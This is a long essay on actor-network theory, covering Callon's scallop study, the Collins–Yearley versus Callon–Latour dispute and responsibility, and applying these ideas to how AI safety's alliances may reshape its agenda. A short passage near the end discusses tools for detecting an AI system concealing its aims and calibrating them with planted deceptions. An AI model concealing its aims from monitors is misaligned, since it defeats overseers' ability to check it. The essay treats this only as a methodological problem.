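# Can actor-network theory judge what a field loses when it wins allies? The case of AI safety

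## What is translation in actor-network theory, and what can it cost?

Actor-network theory is an approach to studying science and technology that traces how people and things form networks. Its best-known founders are the French sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour and the British sociologist John Law. In *The Routledge Companion to Actor-Network Theory*, Blok and Farías place its beginnings in French and British research on science from the late 1970s onwards. They stress that it was a collective achievement, in which Madeleine Akrich, Antoine Hennion, Annemarie Mol and others played a large part. The founders wanted something more modest than the word "theory" suggests. In *On recalling ANT*, Latour (1999) called it a crude method for learning from the people under study how they build their world, and denied that it was ever meant to explain their behaviour.

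In actor-network theory, to translate others is to redefine what they want so that they can pursue it through one's own project. Lezaun (2017), in *Actor-Network Theory*, traces the term to the philosopher Michel Serres, for whom every act of passing on a message also distorts it. In 1981, Callon and Latour broadened it to cover all the persuasion, calculation and even violence by which one party gains the authority to speak or act for another. Translation usually leaves both the allies and whoever recruited them wanting something slightly different. A group with a cause may therefore win allies and find that the cause has changed in the process. People disagree about whether a vocabulary built to describe such changes can also be used to distinguish good ones from bad ones.

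### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

The standard example of translation comes from *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986), which follows three marine biologists who tried to cultivate scallops in a bay in Brittany. Callon used their articles and reports, accounts of meetings, and about twenty interviews.

By the early 1970s the French scallop trade was in difficulty. At Brest, starfish, a run of hard winters and year-round dredging had nearly wiped out the stock. St Brieuc was declining more slowly, partly because its scallops lose their coral (the orange roe) in spring and summer. Buyers preferred scallops with coral, so the boats stayed in port for half the year. In 1972 scientists and representatives of the fishermen met in Brest to discuss whether cultivation could raise production. They mostly discussed a report by three researchers from CNEXO, a French public body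 for ocean research, who had just returned from Japan. Growers there hung collectors in the sea. Scallop larvae attached to these and grew out of reach of predators, and the growers then sowed the young shellfish on the seabed and harvested them two or three years later. *Résultats préliminaires de l'expérience de collecte de naissain de coquille Saint-Jacques*, by the three researchers, Buestel, Dao and Muller-Feuga, gives production in Japan's Mutsu Bay as 430 tonnes in 1963, 6,000 in 1969 and about 40,000 in 1972.

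Nobody knew whether this would work in France. The Breton scallop, *Pecten maximus*, is a different species from the Japanese one, and the fishermen had only seen adults, in their dredges. Success depended on whether the larvae would anchor themselves to a support. In Callon's account, the researchers made this a question that everyone needed answered. Fishermen needed the answer if they wanted an income in ten years' time, colleagues if they wanted to advance knowledge, and even the scallops if they were to survive.

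The researchers then lowered lines of fine-netted collector bags into the bay. Tides disturbed the lines, and parasites and other visitors tangled the collectors. The larvae did better in the inner bay, where the currents were weak, and within five metres of the bottom. They grew slowly on straw and broom, which packed too tightly to let water through. Some collectors caught nothing, and no catch came near the Japanese levels. But about a hundred larvae did anchor. At a meeting in Brest in November 1974, fellow scientists accepted them as evidence about the species, on the one condition that the three researchers acknowledge earlier work. The fishermen's delegates went along without discussion.

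The agreement did not last. In later years the collectors were empty, and the researchers blamed water temperature, currents, predators and disease. The scallops from the one good season lay on the seabed in a reserve behind a concrete belt, until a crowd of fishermen went in one Christmas Eve and took them. The fishermen's delegates had backed a long-term programme, but the fishermen disregarded it without explanation. The researchers' colleagues, the laboratory director and the organisations paying for the experiment began to have doubts. Callon's account ends with the three researchers redesigning their collectors and starting a campaign to educate the fishermen.

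Readers have interpreted Callon's scallop case differently. Lezaun retells it as a success, in which the scientists eventually become the spokesmen for everyone else. That fairly describes the situation in November 1974, but Callon presents the case as a translation that failed. He also mentions, almost in passing, that ten years after the conference there was a certified body of knowledge about scallops, a community of specialists, and an organised group of fishermen with privileges to defend. In 1984, according to a note, these fishermen earned about £25,000 a year after expenses for five hours' work a week over six months. So whether the translation succeeded depends a good deal on when one judges it and what one hoped it would achieve.

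### Four stages and three rules

Callon divides translation into four stages, which he admits overlap in practice. In problematisation, the researchers defined the other parties and their problems so that any solution required answering the anchoring question, which he calls an "obligatory passage point". In interessement, they tried to separate each intended ally from its competing ties. They used a net to keep the larvae from the starfish, and graphs of the shrinking stock to steer the delegates away from business as usual. Enrolment was the bargaining through which each party came to accept the role the project gave it. Mobilisation made a few representatives stand for whole populations, with a hundred larvae counting as the species and a handful of delegates as the fishermen of the bay.

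He also sets himself three rules. One is agnosticism, which means that the analyst takes no side on what the actors say about nature, society or themselves. So Callon never calls the belief that larvae anchor themselves an error, even after the nets come up empty. His reason is that sociologists argue about society as endlessly as scientists argue about nature.

Generalised symmetry means describing people and things in one vocabulary. The sociologist David Bloor had already asked sociologists to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. Callon extends the demand to everything in his account, so he describes both larvae and fishermen as "enrolled" and later as "dissidents". He warns in a note that this is not a claim about the scallops' inner lives, since only the way the parties to the affair define the scallops' conduct matters. Writers in this tradition often use "actant",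 a term borrowed from the study of signs, for anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what happens. Blok and Farías call generalised symmetry "widely misunderstood" and present it as a way of leaving open what counts as an actor in a given setting.

The remaining rule, free association, forbids the analyst to sort events into natural and social ones in advance. The analyst must instead follow whatever links the actors make. These rules have had critics from early on. In 1992, for example, the sociologists Harry Collins and Steven Yearley objected that such a study must borrow its knowledge of scallops from the marine biologists.

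### Displacement and treason

In the scallop study, Callon writes that "to translate is to displace". He uses "displace" neutrally, though a reader who cares about some cause will hear a complaint that somebody pushed the real goal aside. The researchers ask the fishermen to shift their attention from this season to later ones, the nets deflect larvae on their way to the sea floor, and the larvae draw the researchers to the parts of the bay where they settle best. The researchers also turn scallops into counts, and counts into curves on a sheet of paper in Brest. The raid on Christmas Eve is a displacement too. Because the word covers both the project's success and its collapse, we cannot use it to mark either as a loss.

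Callon writes that "translation becomes treason" when an agreement breaks down, playing on the Italian saying *traduttore, traditore* ("translator, traitor"). By treason he means a failure of representation. The anchored larvae turned out not to represent later generations of scallops, and the delegates turned out not to represent the fishermen. He never accuses the researchers of betraying their own purpose, which is what people usually mean when they say a movement has sold out.

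Law (2006), in *Traduction / Trahison*, takes the pun further and holds that all representation betrays its object. He illustrates this with Akrich's study of a Swedish machine that presses forest waste into fuel briquettes for industry. Nicaragua was short of fuel and interested in the machine. But its forests were remote and held by Contra rebels, so the project tried rice waste, which would not hold together, and then cotton stalks, which did. Nicaraguan industrial boilers could not burn the briquettes, but bakers and households could use them, and they kept buying as the price rose. Little of the Swedish arrangement remained, yet the country had a new fuel. If every translation betrays something, calling one a betrayal does not help distinguish bad translations from good ones.

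### Four kinds of cost

Discussing what a translation costs requires more precise terms than the scallop study provides. The cost of a translation is what an agenda loses, or what other people have to bear, so that a project can win and keep its allies. This definition covers four different things, and arguments about whether a movement's translations cost too much often confuse them.

One possible loss in translation is that the original aim gives way to another. At St Brieuc, this happened to the fishermen, if it happened to anyone. The plan required them to put the future stock ahead of the present catch, and on Christmas Eve they went back to their old priorities. It does not describe the researchers. Callon's account begins after their return from Japan and says that where they came from and why they act matter little at that point, so it contains no earlier aim to compare with the later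 one. At the end of the account, they are still trying to restock the bay.

Translation can also lose content while the aim stays the same, and the scallop case shows this loss best. The researchers had seen some larvae anchor, in some places, at some depths, on some materials, in one season. Their colleagues at the meeting in Brest accepted the general claim that *Pecten maximus* anchors. That claim could circulate and persuade in a way the nets themselves could not, though the colleagues knew that the numbers were small. But the conditions it left out were the ones that mattered later. According to *Aquaculture extensive de la coquille Saint-Jacques*, a report on an experimental sowing, larvae collection at St Brieuc was still unreliable because each year's yield depended on the state of the breeding stock and on the weather. The general claim may well have been true, but it was a poor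 guide to the next year's yield.

A third possibility is that allies gain a hold over the agenda, which Callon's case only partly supports. The scientific colleagues asked for a share of the credit, which did little more than irritate the researchers. The funders could have stopped the experiment, though nothing in Callon's account suggests that they changed the research question. The fishermen had the strongest hold, but it was the easiest to overlook. No one had bargained for their consent, so no one had found out what they would put up with until they undid the programme in a night. Their influence lasted. Dao, Buestel and colleagues (1985) reported that their techniques could now stabilise production at St Brieuc, but that the human context of the fisheries still ruled out applying all of them. The fishermen could therefore affect whether a plan went ahead, which is different from influencing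 what researchers choose to study.

Finally, people outside the alliance may be harmed. Callon describes almost no harm to outsiders, except to the starfish. The privileges that the fishermen secured presumably kept somebody else out of the bay, but he does not say whom. He includes only actors whom the three researchers themselves invoked, so an outsider they never thought about could not appear in his account. The lack of other victims in it is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

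### Baseline, corruption and improvement

A change that loses something may still be worth making, so we have to say what the project was for before we can judge the change. That stated purpose is the baseline. A change is a corruption if people make it to suit allies and it leaves the agenda worse at serving that purpose. It is an improvement if it leaves the agenda better at serving that purpose, whoever asked for it.

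Pressure from an ally is therefore not enough to show whether a change corrupted a project. The Nicaraguan project changed to meet the needs of cotton farmers and bakers, and if we judge it against the aim of giving a country short of fuel something to burn, every one of those concessions was an improvement. A project can also get worse without pressure from an ally. At one stage, as Law retells it, a new collecting machine stopped compacting the cotton stalks, so air got into the stores and a burrowing pest reduced the stalks to useless powder. No one had asked for loosely packed stalks, so this was a mistake rather than corruption.

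Whether a translation counts as a loss depends largely on which purpose is taken as the baseline. After the raid, the researchers decided to put effort into educating fishermen. If their purpose was to learn how scallop larvae behave, an unruly ally had drawn them away from the nets, which looks like a modest corruption of the project. But if they wanted to keep a living fishery in the bay, the fishermen's conduct was at least half of the problem, and the raid had pushed the researchers towards something they had neglected. Later history lends some support to this second reading. Boursorama's *Les gisements français de coquilles Saint-Jacques se portent "globalement bien", selon l'Ifremer* reports that the French marine research institute Ifremer projected in 2026 that the bay's stock of legal-size scallops would reach a record of about 74,700 tonnes in the coming season. The article attributes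 two decades of recovery to more selective gear and limits on fishing, and does not mention collectors. This falls well short of showing that a campaign in the 1970s saved the scallops, but it suggests that anyone who took the health of the stock as the baseline was right to care about how the fishermen fished.

Callon's three rules don't determine which of these purposes to choose. The researchers said they wanted to advance knowledge of a neglected species and hoped to make the fishermen's lives easier. As long as the larvae anchored, the two purposes were compatible and nobody had to rank them.

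### AI safety and its allies

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. It began with few people and little influence, and it has looked for allies among the laboratories that build the systems, governments, funders and the general public. Laboratories have the models and the computing power, governments can make rules binding, funders pay salaries, and public concern gives politicians a reason to act. But these allies have their own purposes, and the worries about them match the four costs. A researcher who depends on a company's models may gradually turn to problems the company wants solved. A warning about losing control of AI may lose its most important qualifications when it becomes a slogan or part of a statute. A funder may decide which questions count as serious, and people who had no part in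 the decisions may live with the results. Others in the field reply that contact with real systems and institutions has made a speculative agenda more useful. Both sides are describing translations, but they disagree about whether these have made the field better or worse.

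## What was the "epistemological chicken" dispute about?

In 1992 the sociologist of science Andrew Pickering edited *Science as Practice and Culture*, a collection of essays that included nearly ninety pages of the dispute. In *Epistemological chicken*, Collins and Yearley (1992) attacked two groups of colleagues for taking their doubts about science too far. Steve Woolgar, a British sociologist, replied for one group. Latour and Callon (1992) replied for the other in *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, a pun on the University of Bath, where Collins taught. Collins and Yearley (1992) answered their critics in *Journey into space*.

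The dispute was about how to explain scientific belief. Collins and Yearley argued that a sociologist explaining why biologists came to think that scallop larvae anchor themselves may not use the larvae's behaviour as part of the explanation. In defending that position, they asked who is entitled to say what the larvae did. Anyone who wants to judge a translation faces the same question, because the judgement will usually rest on a claim about what actually happened.

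Collins and Yearley belonged to the sociology of scientific knowledge, the mainly British school that explains scientific beliefs by social causes, whether those beliefs are true or false. Shapin (1995), in *Here and Everywhere*, recalls that around 1970 almost everyone accepted that sociologists could explain scientific mistakes or the state of scientific institutions, but almost no one thought they could explain genuine scientific knowledge. The school overturned this consensus, and Collins took a strict line within it. According to Iseda, in *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, he asked sociologists to proceed as though the natural world had no effect on how people perceive it. Shapin, himself a member of the school, says that almost everyone in it treated this rule only as a method, not as a denial that nature matters. A sociologist can explain two rival beliefs in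 the same way without calling them equally true.

### The last one across the road

The title comes from the game of chicken, in which players dash across a road in front of oncoming cars. The last to cross wins, and the others are cowards. Collins and Yearley thought their field had started playing this game with theories of knowledge.

In Collins and Yearley's telling, the sociologists of the 1970s went first, by explaining accepted science without appealing to its truth. Others then noticed that these sociologists still trusted what scientists told them in interviews, and began to study how scientists talk instead. Woolgar and the "reflexivists" went further and asked why anyone should trust a sociologist's text more than a physicist's. Some of them wrote in experimental forms, such as invented dialogues, so that readers could see how the text achieved its effects. Callon and Latour seemed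 to go furthest, by giving up the distinction between people and things. Each new group could call its predecessors timid for leaving something unquestioned. Collins and Yearley saw little to gain from this kind of doubt, which has no natural end because someone can always question whatever the last doubter relied on.

Collins and Yearley proposed to stop the escalating skepticism early and without embarrassment. They argued that a scientist at the bench should be a naive realist about nature, because that is how experiments get done. A sociologist should be just as naive about the social world, treating people, their skills and their agreements as real, and should set nature aside when explaining what scientists come to believe. They call this switching between attitudes "alternation". The same person can do both, as Collins did when he moved between discussing detectors with physicists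 and writing about how physicists settle disputes.

Alternation is a working policy, and its defenders never proved that doubt has to stop at social facts. A determined sceptic could ask why we should doubt gravitational waves but not agreements among physicists. Collins and Yearley gave the practical answer that sociologists have to take something as given, and society is what they know about. Iseda suggests that "sociological foundationalist" would describe Collins better than his own label, "empirical relativist". That seems right, and Callon and Latour went on to attack this foundationalism.

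### Who knows what the scallops did?

Collins and Yearley mainly objected that Callon and Latour's radicalism took the field backwards. Sociologists had spent twenty years showing that scientists' authority depends on human agreement as well as on access to nature. But if scallops and door closers count as actors, somebody has to determine what they did and how much difference it made, and that is the work of scientists and engineers. A sociologist who treats things as actors will therefore end up repeating the experts' own account, they argued, as sociologists did before 1970.

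Pickering (1993), in *The Mangle of Practice*, restates the charge as a dilemma. A sociologist can treat what scientists say about material things as human accounts, and explain those accounts sociologically like any other belief. Or the sociologist can take the powers of material things seriously in their own right, but must then defer to the people who have the instruments and concepts to describe them. Collins and Yearley thought only the first option left sociologists with anything of their own to say.

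The scallop study was one of their two examples. Callon's explanation depends on whether larvae anchored in the collectors, and he had learned about that from the three biologists he was studying. His critics argued that if he wants to use the behaviour of scallops in his explanation, he should show that he understands scallops at least as well as the biologists do, and preferably better. Otherwise he is repeating the biologists' opinions in a new vocabulary. They also doubted that his account was very symmetrical, because Callon controlled the narrative throughout, and a fully symmetrical study would presumably have to include the scallops' own account.

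Their other example was a 1988 article in which Latour, writing as Jim Johnson, discussed a hydraulic door closer. People forget to shut doors, and porters hired to do it get bored and wander off, so a building's managers fit a device that uses the push of each person coming in to close the door behind them. To show how much work the device does, Latour asks readers to imagine what people would have to do without it. He also notes that a stiff door closer discriminates against small children and the elderly. Collins and Yearley saw this as an ordinary engineer's account of what a mechanism does and what labour it saves. In his abstract of the reply, Latour sums up the accusation as one of bringing back "naturalism and technical determinism", that is, explaining beliefs by nature and social life by machines.

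A logical argument accompanies the one about credentials. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, uses Collins's work to illustrate the claim that historians who use scientific knowledge to explain scientific knowledge argue in a circle. Suppose we want to know why biologists concluded in 1974 that *Pecten maximus* anchors. We answer that the larvae did anchor. If asked how we know that, we cite the biologists' conclusion, so we have used the belief to explain itself.

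Bouterse is sceptical of what he calls the "No Nature" principle, the rule that nature should play no part in explaining how science develops. His discussion of David Bloor suggests why. Bloor considered the American physicist Robert Millikan, who believed in electrons, and his opponent Felix Ehrenhaft, who did not. Electrons were present in both men's laboratories, so they cannot explain why the two disagreed, and Bloor concluded that the electron "drops out of the story". Bouterse replies with an analogy. If rain falls on two people and only one has an umbrella, the umbrella explains why one stayed dry and the other didn't, but the rain still caused the other to get wet. Similarly, part of the reason Millikan believed in electrons rather than in smaller sub-electrons may well be that the universe contains electrons.

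The case for citing nature in an explanation is even stronger at St Brieuc, because colleagues who had accepted the claim that scallops anchor began to doubt it once the nets came up empty. An explanation that left out the empty nets would need a purely social reason for their doubt, and there is no sign of one in Callon's account. So Collins and Yearley's general ban on citing nature looks too strong.

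The credentials argument still holds in part. Callon could report that the bags were empty without being a marine biologist, much as he could report how many delegates came to a meeting, although he needed some trust in his informants to tell *Pecten maximus* from the other young shellfish in the bags. But he could not say why the bags were empty, because choosing among the researchers' several explanations would have taken the kind of knowledge that Collins and Yearley accused him of lacking. He followed his rule of agnosticism and did not choose, which avoided the problem but left us without a diagnosis.

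### A second axis

Latour and Callon replied that Collins and Yearley placed every account of science on a single line between nature and society, so that whatever an author took away from society had to go to nature. On this view, anyone who treats scallops as actors has moved towards the scientists' end of the line, and sociologists should move towards the other.

Callon and Latour rejected the line because both of its ends, nature and society, need explaining. At St Brieuc, nobody knew at first how the larvae would behave or whether the fishermen would act as a group. The fact about the species and the alliance behind it took shape together and later weakened together. On this view, it makes no sense to explain beliefs about nature by treating society as fixed, since the researchers were trying to settle both at once. Callon and Latour said they had never wanted to give a social explanation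 of anything. They wanted to explain society, and thought things were a large part of what holds it together.

So Callon and Latour drew a second axis, at right angles to the original one, to measure how settled things are. Toward one end, people still dispute what a scallop or a fisherman will do, and toward the other, everyone takes it for granted. A claim may start as one laboratory's conjecture, become accepted as fact, and later be disputed again. The analyst follows it along this axis without deciding beforehand whether it belongs to nature or to society. Pickering explains the idea through semiotics, the study of signs. Characters in a text appear, fade, change places, and can turn from real beings into figments and back, and Callon and Latour wanted the same freedom when writing about larvae and detectors. Pickering adds in a note that he is not too confident he understands their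 position, and suspects that many of their critics and admirers are no better off.

The second axis allowed them to accuse Collins and Yearley of a series of mistakes, four of them central to the argument. First, Collins and Yearley supposed that the only way to talk about things is in the finished language of experts. But a sociologist who arrives during a controversy hears scientists contradict each other, so there is not yet a single expert account to defer to. Second, they called scientists naive realists at the bench, when people doing research spend much of their time wondering whether a result comes from nature or from faulty equipment. Third, their joke about the scallops' side of the story wrongly implied that calling a scallop an actant credits it with wishes. Fourth, they exempted society from their own scepticism, trusting in groups, interests and negotiations as naively as they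 said physicists trust in particles.

They used the example of a speed bump to show what the single line leaves out. A university wants drivers to slow down on its campus. It could put up signs, which appeal to respect for rules, or post a guard. It could also lay a hump of concrete across the road, so that even a driver who cares nothing for pedestrians slows down to protect the car's suspension. The concrete slows the traffic, but somebody put it there in place of a guard, and the driver's reason for slowing has changed from consideration for others to the cost of repairs. This is translation in the sense of the scallop study, with an artifact in place of an argument. An analyst who has to classify the speed bump as either natural or social will leave out part of what happened.

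This is an effective answer to the charge that Callon and Latour had reverted to technical determinism, but a weaker answer to the credentials argument. Their best examples are everyday objects that require little expertise to understand. Everybody who drives knows what a speed bump does to a car, and everybody who has walked through a swinging door knows what a door closer is for, so a sociologist needs no credentials to describe them. Most readers have no such everyday knowledge of scallop larvae, or of most other things that scientists study.

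They could fall back on Callon's original caution that only the way the parties define the scallops' conduct matters. That answers the demand for credentials, but it also gives Collins and Yearley much of what they wanted, since the analyst would again be studying human accounts of scallops. Pickering, who sympathised with the actor-network approach, made a similar complaint. He liked its promise to treat science as a realm of machines and substances that do things, but found the turn to semiotics "a kind of retreat" into texts. He also thought that treating people and things as exactly symmetrical misdescribes people, because they act with intentions, unlike quarks and machine tools.

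Pickering tries to resolve the dispute by looking at how research unfolds over time. He argues that while research is under way, the scientist has no advantage over the sociologist, because neither knows what the next machine will do. Scientists find out by trying things, meeting resistance and adjusting, which he compares to tuning a radio without knowing what the signal should sound like. He cites the physician Ludwik Fleck's account of the Wassermann test for syphilis, which came out positive in barely 15 to 20 per cent of confirmed cases in early trials and at least 70 per cent after years of collective adjustment. A sociologist could follow this process without claiming to know in advance where it would end.

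I think this does more to defend the sociologist's account of how a science develops than any judgment of its results, though Pickering doesn't make this point. A sociologist with some patience and access to the laboratory can follow the tuning of the Wassermann test, but somebody has to know which patients have syphilis to say that the test now works.

### Weber's detector

Callon and Latour also applied the argument to Collins's own study of the search for gravitational waves. Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts that moving masses send out very faint waves of gravity. In the late 1960s the American physicist Joseph Weber built a detector for them, and in 1969 he announced that it had picked some up. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. By 1975 they agreed that something had been wrong with Weber's experiment.

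Collins asked how they could have known. A good detector gives the correct result, but the correct result depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth, and physicists needed a good detector to find that out. Collins calls this circle the experimenter's regress. As Iseda recounts, the scientists Collins interviewed decided whether to trust a result partly on the basis of the experimenter's honesty, personality and nationality, the size of the laboratory, and whether the experimenter worked in industry or at a university. Many also said that Weber's detector had failed a calibration, a check against a known signal. Collins did not think this broke the circle, because a detector that responds to another kind of pulse may not respond to gravitational waves, and physicists who accept the substitute are already assuming something about what the waves are like.

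Latour and Callon objected that this was asymmetry in the opposite direction. Collins had excluded the waves and the detectors from his explanation, so he had to explain the end of the dispute entirely through reputations and negotiations. But a physicist's reputation depends partly on having built instruments that worked. The community whose agreement was supposed to explain the outcome was therefore held together partly by the apparatus Collins had left out.

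The criticism is fair. Collins could reply that he never denied that apparatus plays a role in physicists' lives, only that sociologists may use it as an explanation. But this reply restates alternation without giving a new reason to accept it.

A more damaging criticism came from outside the dispute, from the physicist and historian Allan Franklin, whose argument Iseda summarises. Franklin went back to the technical record. Weber had processed his data with a non-linear algorithm, while most of his rivals used a linear one, and he blamed their failures on the difference. But a few of them had also tried the non-linear method and still found nothing. Weber also admitted an error in his data analysis. Franklin granted that physicists had no formal rule for deciding whom to believe, but he denied that this made their decision unreasonable.

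Collins replied that he had never called it unreasonable, and that "'reasonableness' is a social category; it is not drawn from physics". Iseda takes this as a sign that Collins was less of a relativist than he seemed. Collins explains how physicists stopped believing Weber, and Callon and Latour would explain how a network of people and detectors came to hold together without him. Of the participants in these arguments, only Franklin says that the physicists had good grounds to reject the claim, which he could say because he understood the data analysis. In 2015 the LIGO observatory in the United States detected a gravitational wave. This does not vindicate Weber, whose equipment was far too insensitive to pick up so faint a signal, and judging that also requires knowledge of physics.

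### Woolgar, and the last word

Woolgar objected to the form of the attack, which he called "positionism", the habit of treating inquiry as a choice among fixed positions to occupy and defend. Collins and Yearley had treated reflexivity as one of these positions, and as too extreme. Woolgar saw it as a way to keep asking how any description, including a sociologist's, comes to be accepted as a report of how things are, rather than as a position. The founding rules of his opponents' school gave him some support, since Bloor had required the sociology of knowledge to apply to itself.

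This was a reasonable protest against a tidy story, and Woolgar risked little by making it because he had no position of his own to defend. But it didn't answer Collins and Yearley's practical worry. A sociologist who keeps questioning descriptions must at some point describe something, even if only those descriptions, and then relies on a distinction that the next reflexivist can question.

Collins and Yearley's rejoinder, *Journey into space*, responded to opponents who had just added a dimension, and it continued to defend a human-centred account of science. More than twenty years later, Collins (2014), in *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism*, was still arguing for symmetrical explanation and for relativism as a method.

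Each side won a point in the dispute. Callon and Latour showed that alternation treats society as more solid than is justified, and Collins and Yearley had no principled answer. Collins and Yearley showed that a sociologist who explains an outcome by how things behave must give readers some grounds for the description of that behaviour. Callon and Latour mostly avoided this demand.

### Two ways to explain, and no way to grade

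The philosopher Steve Fuller thought the controversy was narrower than it looked. Both camps accepted that sociologists and historians had shown that evidence alone does not dictate what scientists conclude, but they disagreed about how to proceed from there. Shapin reports a related impatience among colleagues who wondered why interpreting science should require a metaphysics at all.

Fuller's reading explains why such a heated argument is of little use for evaluating a research programme. If Collins and Yearley had won outright, we would explain the 1974 agreement on scallops by the skills, standing and bargaining of the people in the room, whether or not the claim they agreed on was true. We could not say whether the agreement had served the bay well or badly. Collins and Yearley objected that Callon had borrowed the biologists' authority, but they never suggested that he should have assessed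 the biologists' programme.

If Callon and Latour had won, we would have a fuller story that included the nets and starfish, and we could say how settled the claim about anchoring was at each date. But a claim can hold together for decades, with many people and instruments behind it, and still be a bad idea, because the money and careers invested in it help to keep it in place. The second axis measures how hard an arrangement would be to undo, not whether it serves its baseline.

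Latour would not have counted this as a defect, because he thought explanation had too often served as a form of accusation. In *The Politics of Explanation*, an essay from the same period, he wanted the social sciences to bring "the accusation process and the search for responsibility" to a stop.

### Who can say that a safety method failed?

Collins and Yearley used the credentials argument to tell sociologists what to leave alone. We can also use it to work out what reaching a verdict would require, which makes it the most useful thing to come out of the dispute for AI safety.

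Critics of the field's alliances might complain that researchers gave up a promising line of work on controlling advanced systems because the companies they depended on preferred something else. A historian or sociologist can investigate much of this, using letters, budgets and interviews to show who asked for the change and who resisted it. But calling the change a corruption also makes a technical claim, that the abandoned method would have worked better than its replacement. Evidence about motives cannot establish that claim. Somebody has to be able to test both methods, or at least judge the tests that others have run. The same is true of a claim that the companies' influence improved the agenda.

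Testing may itself run into the experimenter's regress. If a tool meant to detect when an AI system is concealing its aims finds nothing in a new system, either the system is hiding nothing or the tool has missed it. To know which, we would need another way of finding out what the system is hiding. Researchers can calibrate the tool by training a system to conceal a known aim and checking whether the tool catches it. This is worth doing, but a planted deception may not resemble one that arises by itself, and Collins saw the same weakness in the calibration of Weber's detector.

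Franklin's account of the Weber case suggests how competent people proceed in such a situation. They vary the method, as the physicists did when they tried Weber's algorithm on their own detectors. They also look for mistakes in the analysis and ask whether independent groups find the same thing. These checks don't prove a conclusion, but they can make one much more reasonable than another. An outsider who observed only that the question was "socially negotiated" would miss most of the reasons for preferring one conclusion to another.

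An outsider can learn enough to judge, so competence here does not require a job at the company whose system is under test. If it did, the credentials argument would leave every verdict to the allies whose influence was in question. Franklin was not one of Weber's competitors. Collins spent more than three decades among gravitational-wave physicists, according to Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, and in *Third Wave of Science Studies* he and Evans later studied expertise instead of truth. The argument rules out a verdict from someone who has not learned enough to judge and relies on nobody who has.

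In a young field, even experts can also find it hard to tell whether a method has failed or only needs more work. The three biologists at St Brieuc knew more about scallop larvae than anyone else involved, and still could not say why their collectors were empty. Any competent examiner would have judged the early Wassermann test a failure, and would have been right about the test as it then was. Anyone reporting that a safety method failed should therefore specify which version failed, on which systems, and by what measure. Researchers may have been wrong to drop a method that only needed tuning, but the possibility that it might have improved is not evidence that it would have.

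Skill in testing also doesn't settle what to test for. A marine biologist can tell the fishermen of St Brieuc whether larvae are anchoring this year, but has no special authority on whether they should give up part of this season's catch for the sake of a later one. Similarly, an engineer who can show that a monitoring tool catches nine out of ten planted deceptions has not shown that the field was right to spend its effort on catching them.

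## Does treating people and artifacts alike hide who is responsible and who loses?

People who say that a company corrupted a research agenda are usually blaming someone. The accusation normally implies that some person or organisation had a duty to the agenda, knew or should have known what was happening to it, and could have acted otherwise, although a field can also become corrupted without anyone behaving badly. A hard winter can ruin a fishery, but it can't be blamed for doing so. Critics of actor-network theory argue that describing winters and companies in the same terms leaves out this difference. They also argue that studies in this tradition overlook the people who lose when an alliance succeeds.

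### Larvae cannot break a promise

Callon uses the word "dissidents" for both the larvae that stopped anchoring and the fishermen who raided the reserve. But the fishermen could have left the reserve alone for another year. Their delegates had backed the programme, so someone could accuse them of breaking a promise, and they could answer that nobody had asked them before the delegates made it. We can't have that argument about the larvae because they hadn't agreed to anything.

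The difference affects what the researchers should do next. If currents empty the collectors, the researchers need better collectors. If fishermen wreck the reserve because nobody consulted them, the researchers may owe them a hearing, and may even be partly to blame. Callon leaves readers to notice that, by campaigning to educate the fishermen, the researchers blamed the fishermen's understanding when the problem may have been the bargain.

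The historian of science Simon Schaffer made a related complaint in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Bruno Latour*, his 1991 review of Latour's book on the French microbiologist Louis Pasteur. New Left Review's *Latour's Metamorphosis* describes the book's theme as any scientific dissenter's need to recruit others, such as researchers, funders and the public. Latour counted microbes among Pasteur's recruits. Schaffer called this hylozoism, the old doctrine that all matter is alive, because it gave microbes something like purposes and interests. He worried more about historical explanation than about blame. If the microbes settle a dispute, the historian no longer has to explain how one side persuaded everyone else to accept its reading of an experiment.

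The same omission can hide misconduct. In *After the individual in society*, Callon and Law (1997) retell Pasteur's demonstration at the farm of Pouilly-le-Fort, where visitors watched some sheep die of anthrax while vaccinated ones grazed in infected fields. Pasteur could speak as a great scientist, they write, because there were "no dissident voices in the network". They describe Pasteur as a network of laboratories, bacteria, notebooks, statistics and, if the historian Gerald Geison was right, vaccines that his colleague Joseph-Henri Toussaint had treated chemically.

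Geison argued from Pasteur's notebooks that Pasteur had used a chemical method much like Toussaint's while letting the public think he had used his own. If that is true, Pasteur misled people and took credit that belonged partly to someone else. Nothing in Callon and Law's list is false, but they include this possible injustice as one more item between the statistics and the sheep. Nobody could learn from the list that Toussaint had a grievance.

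Pickering objects to symmetry because people act with intentions and machine tools do not, which bears more directly on responsibility. In his account, scientists aim at things that do not exist yet, such as a working detector, and change their aims when their materials do not behave as planned. Someone who can set and revise an aim can usually explain it, which is part of what we expect when we hold a person to account.

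But people can be at fault for harm they didn't intend. We blame a driver who runs someone over while reading a message, because drivers have a duty to look. A research agenda is probably more likely to go wrong unintentionally than through a plot. A funder prefers results within two years, a researcher picks a question that fits, and reviewers get used to such questions, but nobody intends the old question to disappear. To decide whether anyone is at fault, we would need to know who had agreed to make sure it was still studied.

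### The gun and the laboratory director

Latour's best-known reply to such worries uses the American argument over gun control, in which one side says that guns kill people and the other that people kill people. Latour thinks both sides wrongly treat the person and the object as fixed. An angry man who picks up a gun can do things he couldn't do before, and his goals may change too, so that he sets out to frighten somebody and ends up shooting. The gun also changes, since it harms nobody while it lies in a drawer. Latour therefore attributes the killing to the man and the gun together and says they share responsibility for it.

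This is a sensible account of causes. An investigator who looked only at the man's motives would miss the people who made the gun, sold it and made the sale legal. Following the gun is a good way to find these people, who may also be answerable. But the gun itself is "responsible" only in the sense that frost is responsible for a burst pipe, because it has no reasons for a court to question, as the man had for firing and the dealer had for selling him the gun.

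Callon and Law admit that refusing to separate people from things in advance "sounds antihumanist and amoral". Part of their answer is that people draw this boundary differently in practice. People disagree about when an embryo becomes a human being and when doctors may turn off life support. We accuse dogs but not cars of attacking children, and eighteenth-century courts put animals on trial. But people have these disputes largely because so much depends on the answer, including who deserves protection and who can bear blame. Hard cases also don't cast doubt on clear ones, such as whether the scallops at St Brieuc could be blamed for what they did.

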